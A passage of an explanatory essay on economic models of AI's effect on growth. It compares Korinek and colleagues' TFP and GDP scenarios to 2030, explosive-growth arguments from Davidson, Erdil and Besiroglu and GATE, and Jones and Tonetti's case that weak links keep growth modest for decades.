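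From these starting points, m and d follow S-shaped curves to their assumed 2030 values. The three 2030 values for m span the range of published ratings of what AI could feasibly do. The ceiling on m is 0.624, the share of employment in cognitive occupations. These occupations include teachers, doctors and nurses, so the model treats much hands-on work as eventually open to AI, even though it leaves out robots.

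Anthropic's economists base the gain per use on field trials and on firms at the frontier of AI use. They set it at 0.30 to 0.45, about a quarter of their company's own estimate from Claude conversations. In the modest scenario, the gain does not improve over time.

About half of the use of Claude's chat product looks like automation, as does about three quarters of the use by companies that build Claude into their own software. The modest scenario's value of 0.50 therefore matches current chat use, while 0.90 assumes that people mostly delegate. The modest scenario's value for new tasks, also 0.50, matches estimates for the United States in 1987–2017. New tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the four decades before that, but no scenario assumes they will do so again.

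These inputs also provide a check on Acemoglu's forecast. Multiplying the mid-2026 readings by a gain of 0.35 and a labour share of 0.6 gives a TFP gain of about 0.3 percent so far, which is about 40 percent of what he expected over ten years, in about a quarter of the time. This figure is only inferred from usage, since nobody has observed the gain in productivity statistics.

### From tasks to TFP

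The first-order estimate uses the same formula as before, with a labour share of 0.6:

- modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.7 percent
- substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent
- extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 14.4 percent

The full model, a system of 44 equations, gives TFP gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent, almost exactly what the four multiplications give. It falls slightly short of them in the extreme case because σ is below 1, so further savings on tasks that are already cheap raise TFP by less. AI's contribution to research partly offsets this, but it adds less than half a percentage point because research in the model still depends on physical work.

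The modest scenario is Acemoglu's estimate with slightly different inputs. He has AI affecting 4.6 percent of tasks with a saving of 27 percent, while the modest scenario uses 4 percent and 0.30. The extreme scenario uses the same theory, but its TFP gain is twenty times as large because AI does 7.5 times as much work and saves 2.7 times as much on each task.

MIT Stone Center converts the three gains to annual averages of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points over the six years from 2024. Even the substantial scenario's average is below Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points, though most of that scenario's gain comes after 2027.

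### From TFP to GDP

GDP rises by much more than TFP because AI also leads to investment.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| TFP growth that year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

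When a firm hands a task to AI, the money it used to spend on wages goes to the owners of capital instead, even if the saving is small. Higher demand for capital raises its return, which attracts more investment. The automation share therefore has a large effect on GDP, although it has no first-order effect on TFP.

More than half of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario comes from investment. The TFP gain multiplies GDP by 1.13, and the additional capital multiplies it by roughly another 1.24, because capital's weight in production rises from 0.40 to 0.55 as machines take over tasks. Unemployment of 12 percent then lowers GDP by about 5 percent, which leaves it about a third higher overall.

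The growth rates are high in 2030 because that year falls on a steep part of the adoption curve. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work rises from 1.4 percent to 30 percent in three and a half years.

### How much depends on capital

The step from TFP to GDP depends on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 3, so a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. At that elasticity, the capital stock grows by about a quarter if the net return rises one percentage point from its normal 6.5 percent. They chose half of a published long-run estimate, which comes from a model whose economy takes decades to adjust. They acknowledge that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but justify it by noting that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that it takes a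 year or two to build.

As a test, they reran two scenarios with other elasticities. An infinite elasticity means that investors supply any amount at the normal return.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP above the no-AI path | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Extreme: GDP above the no-AI path | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Extreme: capital above the no-AI path | 33.5% | 56.3% | 67.1% | 82.2% |
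| Extreme: average wage against the no-AI path | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

The test doesn't show how much investment each column requires, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Without AI, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, and maintaining it and expanding it by 2 percent a year takes about a quarter of GDP. The extreme scenario adds capital worth about 2.2 times 2024 GDP, nearly all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That would take about half of GDP in those years, on top of ordinary investment, so total investment would have to average around three quarters of GDP.

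Korinek and colleagues allow for some of the money to come from abroad, but someone would still have to build the equipment. Even with an elasticity of 1, the additional investment comes to about a third of GDP a year, and the substantial scenario needs about 13 percent. I therefore trust the TFP gain of 13.4 percent, given the assumptions about AI, more than the GDP gain of 32.4 percent by 2030. The model also lacks the usual link between faster growth and higher interest rates. Korinek and colleagues plan to add this link, which could raise the return to capital substantially.

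The table's last row shows why the elasticity matters to workers. If capital is scarce, its owners collect most of the gain, and average wages can end up lower than without AI. At the central elasticity of 3, total labour income in the extreme scenario is within 1 percent of its no-AI level, so almost all of the increase in GDP goes to capital. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than without AI and 18 percent of them are unemployed, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher.

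How fast cognitive wages fall also affects output, though less than capital does. If these wages adjusted immediately, they would be 42 percent below the no-AI path, few people would lose their jobs, and GDP would be 36.6 percent higher instead of 32.4 percent. If wages were very rigid, unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24 percent and the GDP gain would shrink to 29.2 percent.

### What 10,980 Americans expect

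In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed a representative sample of 10,980 US adults for Anthropic about the model's main assumptions. It asked them when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine business emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and how widely people would use AI for the tasks it can do. It also asked how much time AI saves, whether AI works alone or with a person, and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation.

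The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues translate into an m of 0.44. The other median answers give a d of 0.40, a log gain of 0.44 and an automation share of 0.47. Running each person's answers through the model produces a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent and growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, very close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, growth ranges from 3 to 10 percent.

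The model calculates the growth rates from survey answers, and none of the respondents forecast GDP. It uses answers only from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030 (a random part of the sample got questions about 2027 instead). Respondents differ widely even on the basic question of how much time AI saves on a task that suits it. About 30 percent think it saves none, while 49 percent think it at least halves the time.

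The match with the substantial scenario also depends on how capability was measured in the survey. Employed respondents separately estimated the share of their own working hours spent on tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. Among cognitive workers the median answer was 27 percent, compared with 71 percent from the list of eight tasks. Using 27 percent would lower m to about 0.17, less than in the modest scenario. With the other median answers unchanged, the first-order TFP gain would fall from 4.6 to 1.8 percent. The survey data don't show whether people underrate how exposed their own jobs are or the eight tasks exaggerate what AI can do at work.

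### The $44 trillion remark

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the model its widest publicity in October 2026. At the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok, he said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now.

This is the extreme scenario, in which the economy reaches $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, according to Financial Express. It reaches $36.3 trillion in the substantial scenario and $34.1 trillion in the modest one. Without AI, it would reach about $33.5 trillion, so AI adds about $11 trillion in the extreme scenario and about half a trillion in the modest one.

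Clark did state the condition that AI spreads through the economy "in the coming year", whereas in the model diffusion takes until 2030 to reach 60 percent. He also said that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions, but the scenario contains hardly any. It assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people and leaves the stock of ideas almost unchanged, so the $44 trillion comes from doing existing cognitive work more cheaply and from an enormous amount of new capital.

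Some of the coverage left out the conditions. The News' *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* called the number a forecast and said output could nearly double, although an increase from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is 47 percent. Financial Express stressed that the number was not a prediction, but described a world in which AI performs almost all knowledge work. In the model, AI could do about 80 percent of that work but does just under half.

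The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so Clark's figure can't be treated as what Anthropic's economists expect. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising.

### What the model leaves out

For any given progress in cognitive AI, the scenarios underestimate growth because the model leaves out several sources of it. The model includes no advances in robotics, so physical work never becomes easier to automate. It also omits further improvement in tasks that machines already did before 2024, and any feedback in which research leads to better AI.

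Other omissions work in the opposite direction. People who lose their jobs spend less, which could put others out of work, but the model doesn't include this effect. It also leaves out recessions, financial crises and catastrophes caused by AI. Axios adds political obstacles to the list, such as opposition to data centres and demands for a pause in AI development.

The scenarios stop at the start of 2030, largely because Korinek and colleagues doubt that they can leave robots out for longer. Without robots, growth of 15 percent could not continue for long. If AI did every cognitive task, with the gain per task that the extreme scenario reaches in 2030, the paper's formula would put TFP about 30 percent above the no-AI path, and the scenario already includes 13 of those 30 points by 2030. Even if cognitive work became free and unlimited, TFP would level off at about 2.6 times its no-AI level.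 For growth to keep accelerating, machines would also have to take over physical work or keep producing new technology.

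## The case that growth explodes within years

Economists and AI researchers who expect an explosion within years assume that machines will take over physical work, office work and research. They point out that a company can use its savings to add trucks, computers and buildings, but not to increase the number of people. If AI systems and robots could do everything people do, savings could add workers too. An economy could spend part of its output on more of these machines, which would produce the output to pay for still more.

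Some of these workers would do research, which would make all the others more productive. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy centres on this second loop. For most of history, he argues, new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then came up with more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier. From then on new ideas made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth soon stopped accelerating. AI that can do research would restore the loop, because new ideas would pay for more AI systems. Davidson thinks the systems would have to replace people in most jobs for this to happen, including frontier science, starting businesses and running factories. Many economists instead attribute the earlier acceleration to a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution, and their theories give less reason to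 expect another.

### Growth when machines do all the work

Under full automation every input is a kind of capital, so twice as much capital produces twice as much output:

Y = a × K.

Here a is the output that a dollar of capital yields in a year. The economy invests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year:

dK/dt = s × Y − δ × K = (s × a − δ) × K.

Output is proportional to capital, so both grow at the rate

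g = s × a − δ.

No term on the right-hand side shrinks as the economy grows, so investment alone can sustain growth indefinitely, whereas in the textbook economy such growth eventually stops.

Growth need not be fast, though. If capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, 20 percent of output is invested, and each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy grows by only 3 percent a year, the rate at which the world economy already grows.

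| Share of output invested | Growth, a = 0.4 | Growth, a = 0.8 | Growth, a = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 11% | 30% |
| 40% | 11% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 19% | 43% | 100% |

Other estimates of the ratio of output to capital are lower than Jones and Tonetti's 0.4. Erdil and Besiroglu use US figures of $20 trillion of output and $70 trillion of capital, a ratio of 0.29. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) starts from world output of $110 trillion and a capital stock of $450 trillion, a ratio of 0.24. At 0.24, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output only just replaces the capital that wears out.

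Full automation alone would not make growth explode. If machines did every job but a dollar's worth of them produced no more than a dollar's worth of capital does now, the economy would grow at an ordinary pace or not at all. An explosion would also need something like cheaper AI labour, more investment or a stream of new ideas.

### How cheap an AI worker must be

Capital yields little today partly because people are scarce. With full automation, a depends on what it costs to add an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu work this out with a textbook production function in which labour has an exponent of 0.7 and other capital 0.3. Growth is fastest if 70 cents of every invested dollar buys AI workers and 30 cents buys everything else. With US data for 2019, each dollar of capital then yields

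a ≈ 1,260 / c^0.7,

where c is the cost in dollars of an AI worker as productive as the average American. The table applies this formula with 20 percent of output invested. Its last column allows for computer chips wearing out or becoming obsolete much faster than buildings do.

| Cost of an AI worker | a | Growth if all capital loses 5% a year | Growth if AI workers lose 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
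| $100,000 | 0.40 | 3% | −15% |
| $40,000 | 0.76 | 10% | −7% |
| $15,000 | 1.50 | 25% | 8% |
| $12,000 | 1.76 | 30% | 13% |
| $6,800 | 2.62 | 47% | 30% |

A negative number means that the machines wear out faster than the economy replaces them.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at $15,000. They take a published best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and price that much computing on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. In their main calculation, which ignores depreciation, saving 20 percent of output is enough for explosive growth. They add that with depreciation of 30 percent a year, the saving rate would have to double to 40 percent.

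However, $15,000 is roughly the cost of one *year* of an AI worker's time, because the calculation spreads the price of the chip and its electricity over three years of use. The growth formula needs the full price of adding a worker. In *GATE*, an H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second and costs $40,000, which puts today's economy in the second row of the table. An economy made of such chips would grow by 10 percent a year at best, which is too slow for an explosion, even if each chip replaced an American employee for three years and was much cheaper than the employee. With realistic depreciation, that economy would need to invest far more than 20 percent of its output just to maintain itself.

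Falling prices could fix this fairly soon. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years. At that pace, the cost of an AI worker would fall from $40,000 to $12,000 in a little over four years and to $6,800 in about six and a half. Part of that fall has probably happened already, since the H100 is no longer the newest chip. The technology site HotHardware reported that Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin generation in August 2026.

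The brain estimate is the weakest number here. The same source also gives a higher estimate, 10^16 calculations a second, which would make an AI worker ten times as expensive and delay everything by eight years. Better software could just as easily make AI cheaper to run than a brain. These costs cover only thinking. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a spot-welding robot that costs around $100,000. That alone would put a manual worker's replacement in the top row, although mass production would presumably lower the price.

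More investment could make up for expensive AI workers, but only partly. With 5 percent depreciation, growth of 30 percent requires investing 46 percent of output if each AI worker costs $40,000, and almost 90 percent if each costs $100,000. Some East Asian countries have saved around 40 percent. High returns might encourage people to save more, and AI might concentrate income among owners of capital, who save a lot. But people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now.

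### What new ideas add

The argument so far has held technology constant. If machines also do the research, technology improves and a rises over time. Suppose output grows by 1 percent. Capital then also grows by 1 percent, which raises output by d percent, where d measures how output responds when all equipment grows together. Research spending grows by 1 percent as well, which eventually improves technology by r percent. If r + d is greater than 1, each round of growth causes a larger one, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

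Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for r, so d must be above 0.68 for this condition to hold. If nothing is in fixed supply, d should be close to 1, since two identical factories produce twice as much as one. The condition can therefore hold even if land or other fixed inputs pull d somewhat below 1. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, calls this feedback the strongest argument for an explosion.

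The argument that growth will eventually explode is much stronger than the argument that it will explode within years. Suppose an economy has just automated everything. Technology is growing by 1 percent a year, r is 0.32, d is 1, there is no penalty for duplicated research, 20 percent of output is invested and depreciation is 5 percent. If a starts at 0.4, growth starts at 4 percent a year and takes about 55 years to reach 30 percent. If a starts at 0.76, the level implied by AI workers at $40,000, growth starts at 11 percent and reaches 30 percent after about 20 years. A sudden, large increase in the number of AI researchers would shorten both periods, by an amount that depends on how productive the extra research is. Without such an increase, the speed of the explosion depends mainly on how cheap AI labour is when automation is complete, and the feedback from ideas mainly keeps growth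 rising afterwards.

### From computing power to dates

These formulas describe an economy after full automation but don't predict when full automation will happen. For the timing, Davidson's 2021 report relied on other forecasts. One, by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, gave an 80 percent chance of human-level AI by 2100, while his own earlier study had put the chance at about 20 percent. He settled on a chance of more than 30 percent that AI would arrive in time for explosive growth this century.

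That input now looks low. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Replacing Davidson's 30 percent with 80, while keeping his one-third chance that growth then explodes, raises his overall estimate from 10 percent to about 27 percent. This figure is rough because the definitions differ and AGI could arrive too late for growth to explode by 2100. Davidson also gave at least a 25 percent chance that growth will instead slow, so that by 2100 the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

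His next report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), calculates the timing from three quantities. *Effective compute* is the amount of computation behind an AI system, adjusted for the quality of its software. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half as many operations, each operation counts double. The *training requirement* is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task. The *gap* is how much more effective compute is needed for AI that can do all tasks than for AI that can do 20 percent of them, and a wider gap means a slower transition.

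How many years a gap takes to cross depends on how fast effective compute grows. In *GATE*, hardware initially improves by 27.5 percent a year and software by 70 percent, so effective compute grows tenfold about every two and a half years even if spending stays flat. At that pace, a thousandfold gap would take seven years to cross, and a ten-billion-fold gap, the largest that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, would take about 24. Both times would be shorter if spending rose and longer if progress became harder.

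Davidson's median training requirement, as *GATE* reports it, was 10^36 operations, a trillion times what a human brain performs in its first 30 years. Raw computing power alone probably can't reach that, because delays in moving data between chips severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations, according to work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph that *GATE* cites. Better software would have to supply the remaining factor of 100,000 or more, which is about as much improvement as *GATE* allows for after 2025. If Davidson's requirement is right, full automation might be barely achievable with present methods. But his figure is a guess with an enormous range, and a requirement a million times lower would be hard to rule out.

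Korinek and Suh's 2024 model replaces the single threshold with a distribution of task complexity, measured by how much computation each task needs. An index of what machines can do rises exponentially, in line with the computing power used for leading AI systems, which has doubled about every six months. A task becomes automatable once the index passes its complexity. The result depends on whether complexity has an upper limit. If it doesn't, each doubling of the index might automate, say, a tenth of the remaining tasks, in which case growth would stay steady and people would always have some work left. If there is a limit, the index passes it on a definite date, after which machines can do every task.

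Korinek and Suh simulate one case with no ceiling and two with a ceiling, in which full automation takes 20 years or five. Their growth rate of about 18 percent a year comes from the 20-year case. In the five-year case, according to Cunningham's summary, output doubles every four years, which is 19 percent a year. The two rates are nearly the same, which fits the formula for g, because growth after full automation depends on saving and the yield of capital, not on how quickly the economy got there.

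In both cases scarce labour first raises wages, which then collapse once machines are plentiful enough that workers are no longer scarce. From then on a worker earns only what a machine doing the same job would earn, and in the 20-year case wages fall by about 85 percent. Everyone still has a job, because the model lets wages fall as far as necessary. The boom in output and the fall in wages have the same cause, so a forecaster who accepts the boom must explain what would prevent the fall in wages.

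### GATE and its early explosion

In the GATE model, computing power automates work, and the resulting economic output funds more computing power. Investment buys chips and research into better chips and software. An imaginary planner divides the resulting effective compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running the trained systems, which supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. The extra output funds further investment. Once training passes a threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same share of all tasks until AI can do them all.

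Growth takes off earlier in the model than its builders expected. With the default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. For growth to exceed 30 percent, AI must automate about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Cunningham also quotes a lower result, growth of 12 percent with 40 percent of tasks automated, which presumably comes from less favourable settings.

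A simple calculation shows where such numbers come from. Suppose AI automates another five percentage points of tasks every year, can do unlimited amounts of those tasks, and leaves all workers free to move to the remaining ones. The table gives growth over the following year if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.61, as in GATE, or 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti.

| Tasks already automated | σ = 0.61, capital keeps pace | σ = 0.61, capital fixed | σ = 0.3, capital keeps pace |
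|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 31% | 19% | 16% |
| 70% | 59% | 35% | 30% |

The first column of growth rates is close to GATE's results. Growth rises because the same five points are a growing share of the remaining tasks, from a fourteenth at the first stage to a sixth at the last.

The table also shows that the early explosion depends partly on the elasticity. The value of 0.61 comes from the middle of the range found in studies of the whole economy, 0.45 to 0.87, but those studies measure how well capital substitutes for labour. Nobody has measured how well one task substitutes for another, with tasks divided as AI would divide them. With σ at 0.3, growth at the same pace of automation doesn't reach 30 percent until 70 percent of tasks are automated. Economists who expect the explosion to take decades base their main objection on this point.

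Capital is the other condition. GATE starts with a capital stock worth about four years of output, 6.5 percent of which wears out each year. Making that stock grow by 20 percent a year would take 108 percent of output. Capital therefore can't keep pace at first, and the economy has to produce far more with the capital it already has. This again requires a higher a, which in the model comes from adding huge numbers of digital workers to existing buildings and equipment.

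Some of GATE's simplifications make the explosion come too early. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, including physical ones. The model's planner also knows the future and collects the full benefit of research, whereas a company has to guess and loses much of the benefit to competitors. Optional settings relax both assumptions about the planner. The model ignores possible shortages of training data.

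Another simplification lowers GATE's projected growth instead of raising it. The model holds general technology constant and includes only improvements in AI hardware and software, so it leaves out the feedback from ideas that Epoch AI considers the strongest argument for an explosion. As a result, growth in GATE tends to level off after full automation instead of rising forever. The simplification is there partly because the method used to solve the model would break down if growth were hyperbolic.

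The model's starting values are out of date. It begins in 2025 with $200 billion a year of spending on AI computing. In 2026 the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone had spent $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, although not all of that goes to AI. The model's figure for software research, $5 billion a year, is based on even older data. It extrapolates from a 2019 count of authors and assumes pay of $100,000.

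Actual spending was still far below the model's optimal level. Cunningham lists the planner's best investment for 2025 as about $25 trillion, which is more than a fifth of world output and some 60 times what those four companies invested. The date of 2035 for 30 percent growth is therefore probably too early, even if the rest of the model is right. Epoch AI calls GATE's results conditional forecasts and says they don't represent its own expectations.

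### A surge without full automation

Growth could also pass 30 percent for a while if AI quickly automated most tasks and then stopped, leaving people with some of the essential jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this surge in their review. Once the automated tasks are no longer scarce and all workers have moved to the remaining fraction f of tasks, output is higher by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

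The second number in each cell below is the longest the transition can last if growth is to average 30 percent a year.

| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times, 4 years | 4 times, 5 years |
| 25% | 7 times, 8 years | 16 times, 11 years |
| 10% | 27 times, 13 years | 100 times, 18 years |

Partial automation can thus produce explosive growth even if tasks substitute poorly for one another, but it would have to happen extraordinarily fast. With σ at 0.3, AI would have to go from doing none of the economy's tasks to doing three quarters of them in about eight years, with people doing the rest. Other capital would also have to grow as fast as output, or the gains would be considerably smaller.

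Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their three arguments. They point out that the formula assumes unlimited machine labour. If AI only ever multiplied the work done on each task by ten, output could rise no more than tenfold even with full automation. They estimated that all the computing hardware then in existence could run at most 100 million simulated workers, less than 3 percent of the world's labour force. Companies have installed a lot of hardware since, so the number is out of date, but there might still be too few chips to run AI in most jobs when it first becomes able to do them.

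A related doubt is whether people would want the extra output. When the population doubles, so does the number of customers who want food and housing. If the number of AI workers doubles instead, the same people have to consume twice as much each, and without new products they might run out of things worth buying. Erdil and Besiroglu concede part of this, but answer that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

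### Nine objections and the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu also rate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent an explosion. The table shows their verbal ratings as numbers, using their own scale.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents an explosion | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Rules would have to hold worldwide for decades |
| Limited land, energy or capital | 10–33% | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold |
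| Slow automation | 10–33% | It would take 40 years at most, and the last tasks add the most output |
| AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend | 10–33% | Many tasks would have to stay with people, and σ would have to be low |
| Growth that official statistics miss | 10–33% | Past GDP estimates show little bias |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% | AI workers could multiply without it |
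| Customers who prefer people | 1–10% | This probably covers only 5 to 10% of tasks |
| Earlier inventions that didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them replaced labour in general |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | They are too distant to matter this century |

Epoch AI's summary lists three of these as the strongest: regulation, automation that takes a century or more, and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend.

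On regulation, the review compares AI to nuclear weapons, which governments have limited but not stopped from spreading, because the military and economic rewards are so large. It also cites England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The example shows that one country has trouble keeping a valuable technology to itself, but it is weaker evidence on whether countries can restrict a technology at home, as many have done with nuclear power.

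Slow automation could prevent an explosion by spreading out the gains. If full automation makes the world economy 10,000 times larger over 80 years, growth averages 12 percent a year, and over 40 years it averages 26 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think even 40 years is about the slowest plausible case, given the size of the computing gap. They add that if tasks substitute poorly for one another, each one automated adds more than the last, so growth would speed up and pass 30 percent near the end of either timeline. Their argument assumes that the last few tasks take no longer to automate than the earlier ones.

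Unreliable AI would have a similar effect to permanent partial automation, because people would have to stay in charge of important decisions or check the results. The review's pessimistic case, with 25 percent of tasks left to people and σ at one third, still allows output to grow eightfold. An increase of that size would be explosive growth if it took eight years, but unremarkable if it took 50.

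Nine moderate risks add up, even if each rating looks reassuring alone. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevents an explosion would be between 9 and 57 percent, depending on where in each range the true value lies. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless put the odds at about even, and they call anything below 20 percent unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks. They argue that the objections are not independent. Several require a low σ, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and very capable AI would help get around many obstacles at once. This is a fair argument, but it makes their estimate depend heavily on σ and on how much problem-solving ability helps, and they list the second as an open question.

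They also state the odds in two ways. The introduction gives about even odds that AI automates most work *and* growth explodes by 2100, while the discussion gives about even odds of an explosion *if* AGI arrives this century. Both can be right only if AGI is close to certain by 2100 or "about even" is very loose. On their scale, it covers anything from 33 to 66 percent. Both versions cover the whole century, so a reader could accept either and still expect no explosion before 2070.

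## The case that the explosion takes decades

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, accept most of the argument for an explosion. In their model, machines can eventually do every task, output funds research, and research improves the machines. They still find that growth takes decades to speed up, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another and people continue to do some essential tasks for a long time.

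In his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He adds that such weak links delay the benefits of AI but not the harms, because breaking one link is enough to do damage.

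Jones does not doubt AI's progress. According to the newsletter Future Economist, he said at a lecture in Berkeley that technologists had been right about the last few years. In slides from May 2026, he predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) stresses that he also thinks rapid progress in AI can coexist with modest growth for quite a while.

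### What machines contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti start with US data since 1950 and a task model that extends earlier work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The model's list of tasks is fixed. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, but first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

Switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so its costs are the same just before and just after. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti therefore split TFP growth as follows:

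TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus the effect of anything else that changes productivity, such as better products or less efficient use of resources.

Official data don't measure how fast people improve at individual tasks, so Jones and Tonetti infer it. In the private business sector, labour-augmenting productivity, which is roughly output per worker, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Some of this growth came from displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines replaced people in 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, that alone raises labour-augmenting productivity by 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. Subtracting this from 2.3 percent gives a baseline rate of improvement at individual tasks of about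 −0.1 percent a year.

People thus hardly improved at the tasks they kept, according to official figures that already exclude the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti think today's graduate would probably not be much better than one from 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital earned 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti examine (agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software), the gap is at least 3.2 points. These are minimum values if machines tend to take over tasks that use more labour than average. One reason to expect this is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

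To measure how much automation mattered, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did, making those tasks very cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvement in the machines would then have affected almost none of the economy's costs.

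### A history of automation written by ChatGPT

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool produce estimates, an approach they call their "heroic measurement". For each sector, ChatGPT listed 100 or more tasks that had been essential for decades and then judged how much of each one machines did at different dates. Averaged over all tasks in the private business sector, the estimated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

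They reran the accounting with other values of σ, and once with automation at half of ChatGPT's rate.

| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers, points a year | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not given |

The last column is a serious problem for the historical result. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines might hardly have improved faster than people, and by the same method freezing automation would have reduced TFP growth by only a few percent. In software, machines would have improved more slowly than people. The claim that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people therefore depends more on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation than on σ. Jones and Tonetti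 plan to repeat the exercise many times to get a margin of error, but that won't reveal a mistake ChatGPT makes every time.

In the column for σ = 0.5, a loss of 134 percent means that TFP would have shrunk without further automation. For this to be right, people must have become worse at their tasks, or the economy less efficient, by almost 1 percent a year for seven decades. That is hard to believe, so if ChatGPT's automation rate is about right, σ is probably below 0.5.

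### The evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ mainly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A 2022 review of such studies by Gechert and colleagues gives a preferred average of 0.3, while a 2021 study by Oberfield and Raval finds 0.5 to 0.7 and a 2025 study by Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. All of these estimates should be higher than σ. When wages rise, firms do more of the tasks that machines already perform, and they also hand some human tasks to machines. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first. This is a good reason to put σ below Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7, although it doesn't show how far below.

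Their other evidence is the share of income in the private business sector that goes to computers. It has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, a large fall in the price of computing should have raised that share.

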